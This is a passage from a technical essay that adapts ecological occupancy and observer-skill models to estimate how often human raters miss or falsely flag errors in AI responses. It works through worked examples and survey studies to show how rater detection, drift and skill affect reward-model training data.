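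Once the analyst has these values, the formula for a blank history also gives the chance that the species is there anyway. After T visits without a detection:

P(present | no detections) = ψ(1 − p)^T / [ψ(1 − p)^T + (1 − ψ)]

If 30% of responses contain an error and each rater catches 40% of errors, a response still has a 20% chance of containing an error after one rater finds none. The chance falls to 8.5% after three raters find none, and to 2% after six.

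MacKenzie and colleagues applied the model to records from volunteers who listened for frogs and toads at 29 wetlands in Maryland. Volunteers heard American toads at 10 wetlands, or 34%. The model estimated that the toads were present at 49%, with a standard error of about 13 percentage points. Volunteers heard spring peepers, which are small frogs, at 83% of the wetlands, and the model's estimate was only slightly higher, at 85%.

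In simulations with 20 to 60 sites, five visits gave reasonably accurate estimates when p was at least 0.3. Two visits were enough only when p was at least 0.5. With lower detection, the estimate of ψ sometimes reached 1. Guillera-Arroita, Lahoz-Monfort and colleagues (2014), in *Ignoring Imperfect Detection in Biological Surveys Is Dangerous*, give the condition under which this happens, and a small set of ratings can easily meet it. Suppose two raters check the same 100 responses and each flags ten different ones. The best-fitting values are then ψ = 1 and p = 0.1, which would mean that all 100 responses contain an error. Because the raters never flag the same response, the model estimates that they missed most of the errors.

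Developers with a fixed budget must choose between rating more responses and getting more ratings of each. For species surveys, Guillera-Arroita and colleagues report that the best balance usually gives an 85% to 95% chance of detecting a species at least once where it is present. If each rater catches 40% of errors, four or five raters per response would reach that range.

### Allowing for false positives

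The MacKenzie model treats a single flag as proof of an error. Royle and Link (2006), in *Generalized Site Occupancy Models Allowing for False Positive and False Negative Errors*, relaxed this assumption. They wrote p_11 for the chance of a report at an occupied site and p_10 for the chance of a report at an empty one. If y_i is the number of reports from T visits to site i, the likelihood is:

L = Π_i [ψ p_11^y_i (1 − p_11)^(T − y_i) + (1 − ψ) p_10^y_i (1 − p_10)^(T − y_i)]

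The Royle-Link model is a Dawid-Skene model with two classes and one confusion matrix shared by all observers. The class frequency π_1 is ψ, and the rows of the matrix are (p_11, 1 − p_11) and (p_10, 1 − p_10). Because all observers have the same error rates, only the number of reports matters, not who made them. The model has three parameters regardless of the number of observers, which helps when most of them contribute only a few records, but it gives an expert's flag the same weight as a careless rater's.

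It needs at least three visits to some sites, the same minimum as the Dawid-Skene model. Setting p_10 to zero gives the MacKenzie model, which has one fewer unknown and needs only two visits. The table continues the example with ψ = 0.3 and a 40% chance of catching an error, and shows how much the results depend on the assumption that p_10 is zero.

| Flags from three raters | Chance of an error if false positives are impossible | Chance of an error if p_10 = 0.05 |
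|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.5% | 9.7% |
| 1 | 100% | 58% |
| 2 | 100% | 95% |
| 3 | 100% | 99.5% |

A false-positive rate of 5% barely changes what can be inferred from the absence of flags, but it makes a single flag weak evidence of an error rather than proof. With false positives at this rate, an analyst who fitted the MacKenzie model to a very large set of these ratings would estimate that 50% of responses contain an error, when the true figure is 30%.

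Royle and Link tested both models on a North American Breeding Bird Survey route with 50 stops, which observers visited 11 times in about a month.

| Species | Share of stops with a report | Estimated occupancy without false positives | Estimated occupancy with false positives | Estimated false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Jay | 0.66 | 0.723 | 0.694 | 0.007 |
| Common Yellowthroat | 0.72 | 0.723 | 0.364 | 0.101 |
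| Song Sparrow | 0.52 | 0.521 | 0.411 | 0.019 |
| Gray Catbird | 0.38 | 0.407 | 0.307 | 0.012 |
| Ovenbird | 0.84 | 0.840 | 0.425 | 0.165 |

For the Common Yellowthroat, a small warbler, allowing for false positives halved the occupancy estimate. At a false-positive rate of 0.101, an empty stop has a 69% chance of at least one false report in 11 visits. Royle and Link compared the models by AIC, which measures fit with a penalty for extra parameters. AIC strongly favored the false-positive model for the yellowthroat, the sparrow and the Ovenbird, but not for the other two species.

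In simulated surveys with five visits and a true occupancy of 0.6, the model that assumes no false positives gave average estimates of 0.69 to 0.72 when the false-positive rate was 0.05, and 0.76 to 0.82 when it was 0.10. The Royle-Link model's averages were between 0.56 and 0.60, but its individual estimates varied widely when there were only 100 sites and detection was poor, with a standard deviation of 0.21 in the worst case.

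False positives matter most when observers are looking for something rare. Ruiz Gutierrez (2016) warns that a false-positive rate of 3% could inflate estimates of rare events by up to 50%. Serious errors in a good model's responses may well be rare. If 5% of responses contain a serious error, and a rater flags 40% of those responses and 3% of the sound ones, more than half of the rater's flags are false.

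### Explaining presence and detection separately

In the examples so far, every site has the same ψ and every visit has the same p. MacKenzie and colleagues let both vary with measured features, or covariates, through logistic regression:

ln(ψ_i / (1 − ψ_i)) = a_0 + a_1 × (feature of site i)

ln(p_it / (1 − p_it)) = b_0 + b_1 × (feature of visit t to site i)

For the toads, the site feature was whether the wetland was a distinct body of water, and the visit feature was air temperature. For AI responses, the chance of an error might depend on the topic and on which model wrote the response. The chance that a rater catches it might depend on how well they know the topic and how much time they spend. Response length could affect both, since a longer response has more places where an error can occur and more text for the rater to check.

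In a hypothetical dataset, 20% of short responses contain an error and raters catch 60% of those errors, while 40% of long responses contain an error and raters catch 30%. A single rater would flag 12% of each kind. A reward model trained on those flags would treat short and long responses as equally accurate, although the long ones contain errors twice as often. If two raters check each response, both flag 7.2% of the short responses but only 3.6% of the long ones. The lower agreement on long responses shows that raters miss more of the errors in them, and an occupancy model would use that agreement to correct the estimated error rates.

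Multi-species models extend this to many species at once. *Scaling multi-species occupancy models to large citizen science datasets* (2022) gives each species its own detection coefficients and draws them all from a shared distribution, a form of partial pooling. In AI feedback, the "species" could be kinds of fault, such as a wrong date, an invented quotation or a broken line of code. Raters probably find some kinds harder to spot than others, but a rater who reads more slowly might catch more of every kind. The bird model assumes no false positives. A version for raters would need to drop that assumption, because raters can flag faults that aren't there.

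### Two explanations for the same reports

Occupancy models that allow for false positives have the same label-swapping problem as Dawid-Skene models. Swapping p_11 with p_10 and ψ with 1 − ψ leaves the likelihood unchanged, so Royle and Link suggest assuming that p_11 is greater than p_10. The estimates become unstable as the two rates get closer.

Even with that assumption, the likelihood also stays the same if the species is present at every site and nobody ever makes a false report, but some sites are harder to survey than others. Yellowthroats would then be present at all 50 stops, and observers would detect them on 59% of visits to about a third of the stops and on 10% of visits to the rest. Royle and Link acknowledge that no statistical analysis can distinguish between these explanations. They find it hard to imagine a trained observer mistaking the Ovenbird's distinctive call, so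 uneven detection may be the better explanation for that species.

In the rater example, the same pattern of flags could mean that 30% of responses contain an error and raters wrongly flag 5% of the rest. It could also mean that every response contains an error, but 70% of the errors are so subtle that raters notice only 5% of them.

*Site Occupancy Models with Heterogeneous Detection Probabilities* (Royle, 2006) analyzed the same yellowthroat records using models with less extreme variation in detection between stops and no false positives. The best of these models estimated occupancy at 0.77 and fits the data better than the false-positive model, with an AIC of 220.4 compared with 225.6. The drop from 0.723 to 0.364 therefore shows how sensitive the estimate is to the model's assumptions, but does not establish that yellowthroats were at only a third of the stops.

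### Confirmed detections

*Improving occupancy estimation when two types of observational error occur* (Miller, Nichols and colleagues, 2011) divides reports into certain and uncertain ones. At an empty site, an observer makes an uncertain report with probability p_10 and never makes a certain one. At an occupied site, the observer makes a report with probability p_11, and a fraction b of those reports are certain. Because certain reports come only from occupied sites, the model no longer fits the data equally well when the labels "occupied" and "empty" are swapped.

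For AI responses, a flag could count as certain if the rater quotes the false sentence and cites a source that contradicts it, and a second person confirms the contradiction. Suppose raters can support half of their correct flags this way and the other numbers stay as before. One certain flag then proves that there is an error. If one rater raises an uncertain flag and the other two raise none, the chance of an error is 41%, down from 58%, because a rater who had found a real error would have been able to prove it half the time.

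Alternatively, some sites can receive extra visits with a method that never gives false positives. Miller and colleagues combined the two designs in a study of three frog species at 124 sites in and around a park in Maryland. They treated loud choruses and frogs caught by hand as certain detections, and faint calling as uncertain. For the pickerel frog, their occupancy estimate was less than half the MacKenzie model's. However, the AIC evidence for false positives was modest, and for the bullfrog AIC slightly favored the model without them.

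An experiment with recorded frog calls gave a clearer test because the researchers knew where they had played the calls. The MacKenzie model overestimated occupancy by nearly 80%. Both new models were highly accurate when a small portion of the true detections counted as certain.

In simulations, adding visits made the MacKenzie model's bias worse, because each visit is another chance for a false report, and adding sites did little to help. Likewise, hiring more raters won't fix this bias if a single flag still counts as proof. Discarding all uncertain reports also worked worse than modeling them, since uncertain reports still carry some information.

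Later designs confirm either presences alone or both presences and absences at a subset of sites. Ferguson, Conroy and colleagues (2015) simulated both versions in *Occupancy models for data with false positive and false negative errors*. Both gave more accurate estimates than a model that ignored false positives, including when detection varied between sites. Absences are usually harder to confirm than presences. A checker can confirm that a response contains an error by finding one, but must examine every claim to confirm that it contains none.

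Prior knowledge can partly replace confirmed records. *Using informative priors to account for identifiability issues in occupancy models* (Monchy, 2025) separates detecting a sign of an animal from identifying it correctly. In simulations, a prior based on knowledge of the identification step gave less biased estimates than a default prior. A developer could build such a prior from raters' scores on questions with known answers.

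Abubakari, Matechou and colleagues (2026), in *False Positives, False Negatives, and the Detection-Only Problem*, apply this idea to lists of sightings that don't record where people looked and found nothing. Their model allows for both missed species and false reports. It is identifiable because its priors favor higher recording rates where a species is present. Clicks on a "report a problem" button under a chatbot's response similarly don't record which responses people checked and found no problem with. A similar model might be able to use these clicks, but its estimates would depend on the prior.

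### Which rating tasks fit the model

Occupancy models suit tasks in which raters look for something that is either there or not and leave the item blank if they don't find it. They work well for flagging factual errors, broken code or private information in a response, and they can be used for harmful content when the guidelines define the harm clearly. If raters disagree about what counts as harmful, a rater might leave an item blank because they think the content is harmless, and the model would count that as an oversight.

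An occupancy model does not fit a plain choice between two responses, because the rater can't leave the choice blank. If the latent state is "the left response is better", the assumption of no false positives would make every vote for the left response proof that it is better. Without that assumption, the model becomes a two-class Dawid-Skene model in which all raters have the same error rates. To use an occupancy model, a developer could instead ask raters to flag errors in each response separately, then compare the two responses' estimated chances of containing an error.

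The model also requires that a site's occupancy not change between visits. *Applied Raptor Ecology* gives the example of a nest that fails partway through the season. The adults leave or become less conspicuous, observers find nothing on later visits, and the model treats those results as missed detections. If this happens often, the model overestimates occupancy. MacKenzie and colleagues guarded against this by analyzing only the part of the season when volunteers were hearing each species.

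The correctness of a stored response can change even if its text doesn't. A response that names the South African president may be right one month and wrong the next. New guidelines can also reclassify an acceptable response as harmful. An analyst who pooled ratings from before and after such a change would wrongly treat earlier raters who flagged nothing as having missed a problem. To avoid this, the analyst can judge facts as of a fixed date and fit a separate model to the ratings made under each set of guidelines.

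False flags may also cluster on particular responses. Wright (2020), in *Modelling misclassification in multispecies acoustic data*, notes that single-species models are inadequate when false positives come from mistaking one species for another, because false reports then depend on where the other species lives. Similarly, several raters might independently flag a true but surprising claim, and a model with a single false-positive rate would treat their agreement as strong evidence of an error.

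### Ties as missed differences

The idea of detection might apply to one kind of comparison. Some interfaces let raters mark two responses as tied. If the question has a factual answer, such as which response contains fewer errors, a tie can mean that the rater missed a real difference. The following model is a proposal, and its numbers are invented.

Let response A be more accurate in 30% of pairs and B in another 30%, with no difference in the remaining 40%. Each rater answers with these probabilities:

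| True state | "A is better" | "Tie" | "B is better" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is more accurate | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| No difference | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| B is more accurate | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

This is a three-class Dawid-Skene model in which some entries of the confusion matrix must be equal. The chance of missing a real difference is 0.45. If three raters answer "tie", there is a 16% chance that one response is more accurate. If one rater chooses A and two answer "tie", the model gives a 61% chance that A is more accurate, a 33% chance of no difference and a 6% chance that B is more accurate, whereas a majority vote would label the pair a tie. If a second rater switches from "tie" to A, the chance that A is more accurate rises to 96%.

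Repeated ratings allow a partial check. With the probabilities in the table, once one rater has chosen A, the next rater chooses A 41% of the time and B 9% of the time. If raters chose A or B on a whim, later votes would favor neither side. But votes could also favor one side if every rater noticed the difference and some thought it too small to matter, so a one-sided pattern doesn't show that any rater missed it.

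To tell these cases apart, a developer could copy a response, change one fact in the copy, and ask raters which version is more accurate. Every pair then contains a real difference, so the share of ties directly measures how often raters miss or dismiss it. A separate button for "the difference is negligible" would separate raters who dismissed the difference from those who missed it. Pairs of equally accurate paraphrases would show how often raters choose a side when there is no difference in accuracy. The planted errors should resemble those that language models make, because raters may find artificial ones easier to spot.

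### When some errors are much harder to see

Occupancy models are weakest when detection varies in ways that no measured feature explains. Fluent writing could easily cause such variation, because readers may be less likely to notice a false claim in clear, confident prose than the same claim in a clumsy or contradictory paragraph.

Suppose 30% of responses contain an error, as before, and raters catch 40% of errors on average. Now, though, half the errors are obvious, with a 75% chance of detection, and half are well hidden, with a 5% chance. There are no false positives. With three raters per response and a very large dataset, the MacKenzie model would estimate that only 17% of responses contain an error and that each rater catches 69% of them. Counting the responses with at least one flag also gives 17%, so the model hardly improves on a simple count.

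The estimate for individual responses is even worse. The fitted model gives a response with no flags a 0.6% chance of containing an error, but the true chance is 16%. Raters agree on the obvious errors, so the model estimates that they rarely miss any. More ratings would not reveal the less obvious errors if no rater could detect them.

An analyst could let detection vary between items even without knowing why it varies, but choosing how it should vary is difficult. Royle calculated the occupancy estimates that different choices would give when true occupancy was 0.75, average detection was low and each site had five visits. The estimate was 0.51 with constant detection, 0.62 with two levels of detection, and 0.91 with detection that followed a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. Even with 200 sites, a test would reject the constant model only 27% of the time, and each of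 the other two only 5% of the time, which is no better than chance.

Models that fit real data about equally well can also give different occupancy estimates. For the Tree Swallow, three of Royle's models fitted about equally well and estimated occupancy at 0.67, 0.78 and 0.92. The differences shrink as average detection rises, so Royle advises improving survey design instead of using more elaborate models.

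Turek, Wehrhahn and Gimenez (2020), in *Bayesian Non-Parametric Detection Heterogeneity in Ecological Models*, estimate from the data how many groups of sites there are, each with its own detection probability. In their simulations, this was more reliable than assuming constant detection or fixing the number of groups in advance. The method avoids an arbitrary choice of the number of groups, but it can't recover errors that leave almost no evidence in the ratings.

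For AI feedback, better design could mean asking raters to check each claim in turn, giving them a search tool, or assigning responses to people who know the subject. Each change might raise detection rates more for hidden errors than for obvious ones.

### Does modeling detection beat ignoring it?

Some statisticians doubt that adjusting for non-detection is worthwhile. In *Fitting and Interpreting Occupancy Models*, Welsh, Lindenmayer and Donnelly (2013) fitted occupancy models to records of two small Australian birds, the Brown Thornbill and the Yellow-rumped Thornbill, in woodland patches surrounded by pine plantations. Estimated occupancy swung between zero and one, sometimes within the same survey. Welsh and colleagues then simulated a case in which detection depended on how many birds lived at a site. The occupancy model's bias was similar to the bias from ignoring non-detection, and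 they concluded that ignoring it "can actually be better than trying to adjust for it".

Guillera-Arroita and colleagues replied with a wider set of simulations. They measured accuracy by mean squared error, the average squared gap between the estimate and the truth. These results are for two visits per site:

| True occupancy | Detection per visit | Sites | Error of the occupancy model | Error when ignoring detection |
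|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.42 to 0.64 | 55 | 0.047 | 0.017 |
| 0.4 | 0.42 to 0.64 | 165 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| 0.8 | 0.14 to 0.27 | 55 | 0.075 | 0.271 |
| 0.8 | 0.14 to 0.27 | 165 | 0.043 | 0.268 |

Ignoring detection was more accurate than modeling it when there were few sites and detection was fairly good. When detection was poor, ignoring it was far less accurate, and adding sites barely helped. An analyst who ignores detection gets nearly the same estimate in both settings and so cannot tell from the estimate which case applies.

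The reply also argued that the case with varying numbers of birds was extreme. In part of that simulation, more than a fifth of the occupied sites had a detection probability below 0.05. Even there, the occupancy model had a slightly lower mean squared error than the model that ignored detection. With milder variation and 165 sites, the errors were 0.009 for the occupancy model and 0.020 for the other.

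In *Adjusting for One Issue while Ignoring Others Can Make Things Worse*, Welsh, Lindenmayer and Donnelly (2015) replied that cases where the model works do not refute a case where it fails. They agreed that ecologists should not simply ignore imperfect detection. Their main point was that researchers cannot tell from the data whether adjusting for it has improved the estimate or made it worse.

Modeling detection is the better default when there is enough data and the model's assumptions roughly hold, but a good fit does not show that they hold.

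A study of eBird data compared N-mixture models, which extend the occupancy idea from presence to the number of birds, with ordinary regression models, which predict counts without separating abundance from detection. Across 396 sets of bird counts from California, AIC clearly favored an N-mixture model in 199 and a regression model in 102. The N-mixture models usually gave stable estimates of the expected count, which is abundance multiplied by detection. Their separate estimates of abundance and detection were less stable, especially in one version of the model. AIC measures how well a model predicts counts, so a better AIC does not show that an N-mixture model separated abundance from detection correctly.

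Whether a developer training a reward model should account for missed errors depends partly on how the estimates will be used. If raters are equally likely to catch any error, ignoring missed errors makes responses look more accurate than they are but does not change which kinds of response look best. If raters miss more errors in long or fluent responses, ignoring missed errors trains the reward model to favor length and fluency. An occupancy model can correct for length, which is easy to measure, but may not correct for fluency.

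Developers can also check their results by having experts examine a random sample of the responses that nobody flagged. A similar check is often impractical in fieldwork. In the example with hidden errors, the fitted model predicts about one error in a sample of 200 such responses, but the experts would find about 32.

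## Measuring rater skill and its change over time

An occupancy model can let the probability of detection depend on the observer, but the analyst first needs a measure of each observer's skill. The Dawid-Skene model estimates skill from raters who judge the same items. Volunteer bird records rarely allow this, because observers record birds in different habitats and seasons. Ecologists instead compare the number of species an observer lists with the number other people would have reported in similar conditions.

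### From species lists to a skill score

In *Can Observation Skills of Citizen Scientists Be Estimated Using Species Accumulation Curves?*, Kelling, Johnston and colleagues (2015) developed a score of this kind for eBird. A species accumulation curve shows how the number of species on a list grows with time spent searching. It rises quickly at first and starts to level off after about an hour, as the observer runs out of new species to find. Kelling and colleagues expected better observers to have steeper curves.

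Their model predicts the number of species on each checklist. In simplified form, it is:

log(expected species) = a_0 + a_1 h + a_2 √h + habitat and season + search conditions + u_i + v_i h + λ log(n)

Here h is the hours spent searching. Habitat and season include the day of the year and the mix of land cover in a 3-kilometer square around the site. Search conditions include the distance traveled, the size of the party and the time of day. The last three terms describe the observer. The random intercept u_i lengthens or shortens all of observer i's lists, and the random slope v_i changes how quickly those lists grow with search time. The checklist's place in the observer's sequence is n, so λ measures the average improvement with practice. The model assumes that u_i and v_i each follow a normal distribution across observers, which is a form of partial pooling.

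The model predicts the logarithm of the number of species, so its effects multiply that number. If an observer has u_i = 0.2 and v_i = 0.1, their one-hour list should contain e^0.3, or about 1.35, times as many species as an average observer's list from the same search.

Kelling and colleagues scored each observer by using the fitted model to predict how many species they would report on the same hypothetical search. The search starts at 7 a.m. on September 1, lasts an hour and covers one kilometer of average habitat, and everyone is treated as submitting their 100th checklist. Observers can be compared even if they never visited the same place, provided the model accounts well enough for the differences between places.

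Kelling and colleagues fitted the model separately in six regions of the United States, using 825,705 complete checklists from 2004 to 2012. The smallest region had 945 observers and 35,755 checklists, and the largest had 3,660 observers and 312,987 checklists.

They then compared the highest-scoring quarter of observers with the lowest-scoring quarter. The top quarter reported all kinds of species more often, but the difference was small for conspicuous birds and regular visitors to feeders, such as the Great Blue Heron and the Blue Jay. It was largest for birds that are hard to tell apart, such as gulls, and for flycatchers and marsh birds, which people find mostly by sound. Reputed experts, such as people who had written identification articles, always fell in the top quarter. This is useful outside evidence that the scores reflect skill, since the model had no information about reputations.

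However, many individual scores are based on very little data. In every region, at least half of the bottom quarter had submitted five checklists or fewer, and at least half of the top quarter had submitted nine or fewer. Partial pooling keeps these scores from becoming extreme, but they are still imprecise.

Kelling and colleagues also tested whether the scores helped predict which species a checklist would include. They built 120 models, covering 20 species in each region, and tested them on the 10% of checklists they had held back. Adding the observer's score improved 93% of the models by one measure of accuracy and 88% by another. Where it made predictions worse, the loss was small.

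### Adding expertise to an occupancy model

Predicting what an observer will write down is easier than estimating where birds live. Johnston led a 2018 follow-up study that added the expertise score to occupancy models as a feature that affects detection. For 197 of 200 species, observers with higher scores reported the species more often. The score affected detection about as much as search duration did. Including it improved the models' fit and their predictions for new data, but changed estimated occupancy little.

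One possible reason is that experts and beginners visited broadly similar sites. If so, ignoring skill would worsen predictions for individual checklists without greatly changing the comparison between sites. Similarly, if an AI developer assigns raters to responses at random, rater skill scores may improve the estimate for a particular response but barely change the average for a topic. The skill scores should matter more if the best raters mostly see certain topics.

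Johnston also notes that a beginner who can't identify every bird call can still submit a complete checklist, because the analysis accounts for their limited skill. Similarly, a rater could truthfully confirm that they checked a whole response but have missed errors that a specialist would catch.

*Modeling Experts and Novices in Citizen Science Data for Species Distribution Modeling* (Yu, Wong and Hutchinson, 2010) describes an earlier model, the occupancy-detection-expertise model, which divides observers into experts and novices instead of giving each a score. It has four detection probabilities: the chances that an expert reports a species when it is present and when it is absent, and the same two chances for a novice. Each can vary with the conditions of the visit. In annotation-model terms, all experts share one confusion matrix and all novices share another, which is a compromise between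 Dawid-Skene's separate matrix for each rater and Royle-Link's single matrix for all raters.

Yu and colleagues trained the model on eBird checklists from New York state during the breeding seasons of 2006 to 2008. Ornithologists had labeled 32 of the observers as experts and 88 as novices, partly by reputation and partly by inspecting their checklists. The model uses the number of checklists an unlabeled observer submitted, the number of species on them, and the pattern of reports to estimate the probability that the observer is an expert.

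The table shows results for four of the 12 species tested. The accuracy measure is AUC, the chance that a model ranks a checklist with the species above one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column gives the difference between experts' and novices' chances of reporting the species when it is there.

| Species | Ordinary regression | Occupancy model | Occupancy-detection-expertise model | Expert advantage in detection |
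|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Jay | 0.673 | 0.688 | 0.710 | 0.01 |
| Northern Cardinal | 0.683 | 0.707 | 0.709 | −0.02 |
| Wood Thrush | 0.658 | 0.664 | 0.690 | 0.10 |
| Brown Thrasher | 0.658 | 0.692 | 0.695 | 0.17 |

The new model had the highest AUC for all 12 species, but the gains were modest and didn't track the skill gap between experts and novices. Experts had their largest advantage with the Brown Thrasher, where the new model barely beat the standard occupancy model. The comparison models also used an estimate of each observer's expertise, so much of the gain may have come from allowing for false reports. The largest improvement over the standard occupancy model, 0.056, was for the Downy Woodpecker, which novices often confuse with another species.

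Sorting raters into two groups, experts and non-experts, could suit a project in which most people contribute only a few ratings. The developer would need specialists to label some raters as experts, and the model would not capture differences between raters within each group.

### Reporting more and being right

The species score measures how many more species an observer reports than others would in the same conditions, while Dawid-Skene accuracy measures how often a rater's labels match the truth that the model infers from everyone's labels. Someone who often reports things that are not there can therefore have a high species score and low accuracy.

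Suppose two raters each check 100 responses for errors, and 20 of the responses contain one:

| | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of flagging a response with an error | 60% | 60% |
| Chance of flagging a sound response | 5% | 30% |
| Correct flags | 12 | 12 |
| False flags | 4 | 24 |
| Total flags | 16 | 36 |
| Weight of a flag in a Dawid-Skene model | 2.48 | 0.69 |

Scoring raters by their number of flags would give B more than twice A's score, although both found the same number of errors. A Dawid-Skene model with accurate estimates would give A's flags over three times the weight of B's.

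Kelling and colleagues designed their score to measure missed species and left false reports to eBird's review process. Automated filters pick out records that are unusual for the place and date, and a network of more than 900 experts reviews them. Streby and three anonymous colleagues tested this process in *Assessing veracity of web-based citizen science projects* by submitting invented records from 196 simulated users. eBird accepted all 19,295 records of species that its filters allowed for that place and time, and 27 of 93 records that fell slightly outside the filters' limits.

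The audit by Streby and colleagues supports the criticism that someone who pads their lists with plausible local birds could get a higher expertise score without any check catching it. They go further than their results support when they argue that the score measures agreement with eBird's expectations and that the database is irreparably detached from reality. The researchers invented every record, so the audit does not measure how often real volunteers report common birds that were not there.

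An experiment in which the right answers are known gives a better idea of real mistakes. Farmer, Leonard and Horn (2012), in *Observer Effects and Avian-Call-Count Survey Quality*, built an online survey that imitated a bird count, using recordings of rare and common species that sound alike. Experts missed 11% of the common species, while moderately skilled observers missed 54% of the rare ones. The share of reports that were false ranged from 6% to 22% and rose as skill declined. In this experiment, people who missed less also made proportionally fewer false reports, which gives some support to using one score as a rough guide to both.

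Moderately skilled observers were more likely to falsely report common species than rare ones, whereas experts were more likely to falsely report rare species. A reward for finding rare species did not significantly change this pattern. Expert raters might make a similar mistake by reporting a subtle flaw in an answer that has none. A single false-positive rate for each rater would not capture this difference between common and rare cases.

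Asking people how sure they are would not solve the problem. Farmer and colleagues found that observers who believed their records were free of errors were wrong 73% of the time on average, and this overconfidence was similar at all skill levels. Self-reported skill was more informative, since people who rated themselves as experts missed fewer birds.

Self-reported skill can mislead when people have an incentive to claim it. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compared annotators who decided whether "they" referred to one person or several. The researchers discarded the work of 23 of the 41 crowdworkers for inattention and poor quality. Crowdworkers who described themselves as experts in English were less accurate than local students who tried out the task.

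### A score for raters who flag errors

A similar score could work for people who mark errors in AI responses. The following model is a proposal, and it needs no two raters to judge the same response:

log(expected flags) = b_0 + b_1 log(reading time) + features of the response + u_i + λ log(n)

The features would include the response's length, its topic and which model wrote it. As before, u_i is the rater's effect and n is the number of ratings the rater has completed. The score would be the predicted number of flags on one fixed job, such as a 400-word medical answer from a particular model, read for four minutes.

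To stop raters from raising their scores with false alarms, a developer could have a specialist check a random sample of each rater's flags. In the example above, 75% of A's flags are correct but only 33% of B's. Checking 20 flags from each rater would usually be enough to tell them apart, because the 42-percentage-point difference is about three times its standard error. Multiplying each rater's expected flags per 100 responses by the share that are correct gives 12 verified flags for both. The developer should also keep the share of correct flags, since it indicates how likely a rater's next flag is to be correct.

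This score is much less precise than the one for birds because errors are rare. A single list of 30 species gives a count with a standard error of about 18%, if the count varies as the model assumes. A rater who raises 16 flags per 100 responses would need to check nearly 190 responses to reach a count of 30. If the features don't capture most of the differences between responses, a rater who happens to receive flawed responses will also look skilled. Random assignment reduces this risk but can't remove it for a rater with few ratings.

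The score also measures skill only relative to other raters. If everyone misses the same errors, the best rater in the group still gets a high score. Planted errors would give an absolute measure, at least for errors of the same kind.

The species score has no direct counterpart in preference data where raters only choose between two responses, because every rater makes exactly one choice per pair, leaving nothing to count. Skill can then only mean agreement with something else, such as other raters, an answer key or the designers' own choices.

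### When the average falls but individuals improve

A rater's score describes a period of work, and both the rater and the pool of raters can change. Johnston and colleagues show that the average can be misleading. They modeled the number of species on complete eBird checklists from New York state in May of each year from 2002 to 2020, for a random sample of 2,000 observers.

When the model included only the year and the length of the search, the expected number of species reported per hour fell over the period. The trend reversed after the researchers added an effect for each observer, with the same person tending to report more species per hour in later years. Both trends can hold because people who joined later generally reported fewer species than those who had joined earlier, so new observers lowered the average while individuals improved.

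The rise within individuals may not be due entirely to learning. Real changes in the birds could explain part of it, since they would have affected every observer in the state.

The same turnover could distort a comparison between successive rounds of human feedback on an AI model. Suppose that in both rounds, 30% of the model's responses contain an error. In the first round, raters catch 40% of the errors, so they flag 12% of responses. By the second round, these raters have improved and catch 50%, but the developer has hired two newcomers for each of them, and the newcomers catch 20%. The average detection rate falls to 30%, and raters flag 9% of responses. A developer who looked only at the flags would wrongly conclude that the model now makes a quarter fewer errors.

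Preference data have a similar problem, because less skilled raters shrink the fitted Bradley-Terry gap. If the first group of raters chooses the better response 80% of the time and a less experienced group chooses it 70% of the time for the same kind of pair, the gap falls from 1.39 to 0.85. The developer might think the responses had become closer in quality.

Successive rounds usually contain responses from different versions of the model, so a change in the ratings could come from the raters or the responses. To separate the two, a developer could mix some responses from the first round into the second. Returning raters' judgments of the old responses would show how those raters have changed, and newcomers' judgments of them would show how newcomers differ from returning raters. The dataset would have to keep an identifier for each rater, which could be a code instead of a name.

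Comparisons between groups of recruits also need to account for length of service. Researchers had assumed that the quality of new volunteers on the North American Breeding Bird Survey was rising. Farmer (2012), in *Observer error in citizen ornithology*, found that the measure of quality ignored how long each volunteer had served, and found no change in quality after accounting for this. A developer should therefore compare new raters' first few hundred ratings with earlier recruits' first few hundred, rather than with all the ratings those recruits ever made.

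### Change within one person

The term λ log(n) in Kelling and colleagues' model assumes that each tenfold increase in an observer's number of checklists multiplies the expected species count by the same factor for every observer. This captures learning that is fast at first and then slows, but it can't represent someone who gets worse.

Some observers get worse over time. In Farmer's analysis of long-running bird surveys, people who worked alone tended to detect more birds over their first five years and fewer after that. Older observers detected fewer birds than younger ones, especially birds with calls above 6 kilohertz, which suggests hearing loss. Groups reported more species each year, perhaps because members made up for one another's weaknesses.

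*Modeling intra-observer variation in species detections reveals diverse patterns of change* (Crowley, Auer and colleagues, 2026) presents an index of eBird observers' skill that lets each observer's detection rate rise and fall from year to year. The index responded to simulated changes, and in real checklists it showed varied patterns of change. For most species, models with this index predicted reports better than models with a more restrictive measure of observer skill.

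Raters can change much faster than that. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examined CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which 2,571 crowdworkers sorted 10,000 small images into ten classes with an average accuracy of 94.9%. One worker was almost perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. Two others changed more gradually and still passed the attention checks. The researchers picked these three because their accuracy drifted, so the examples don't show how common such drift is.

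Average accuracy can badly misrepresent such a rater. Suppose a rater is right on 90% of the first 120 items and guesses between two labels on the next 80. The rater's average accuracy is 74%, so the log-odds formula gives every vote a weight of 1.05, when the early votes should get 2.20 and the later ones zero. A model that allowed accuracy to change during the session could use the early ratings and ignore the later ones.

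Fatigue can also show in the order of a rater's labels. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three annotators through successive batches of text. The average length of a run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 in the training batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the sixth and seventh batches. Agreement fell most steeply in the batches where two of the annotators produced more long runs.

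Longer runs of the same label are consistent with inattention, but the mix of items can also produce them. If three labels are equally common and come in random order, the average run is 1.5 labels long. If one label makes up 60% of a batch and the others 20% each, the average rises to 1.8, even when the annotator reads everything carefully. Shuffling items across batches would give each batch a similar mix and make the runs easier to interpret.

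Another check is to show a rater the same item twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of AI responses after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of them. The figure was 73.9% when they had called one response much better, and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

Chance alone could explain this overall result, even if no one's preferences changed over the three days. If a person choosing between two options has an 80% chance of picking their favorite each time, two independent choices will agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. Drift would be a better explanation if agreement fell as the interval grew, or if most of the changes went in one direction.

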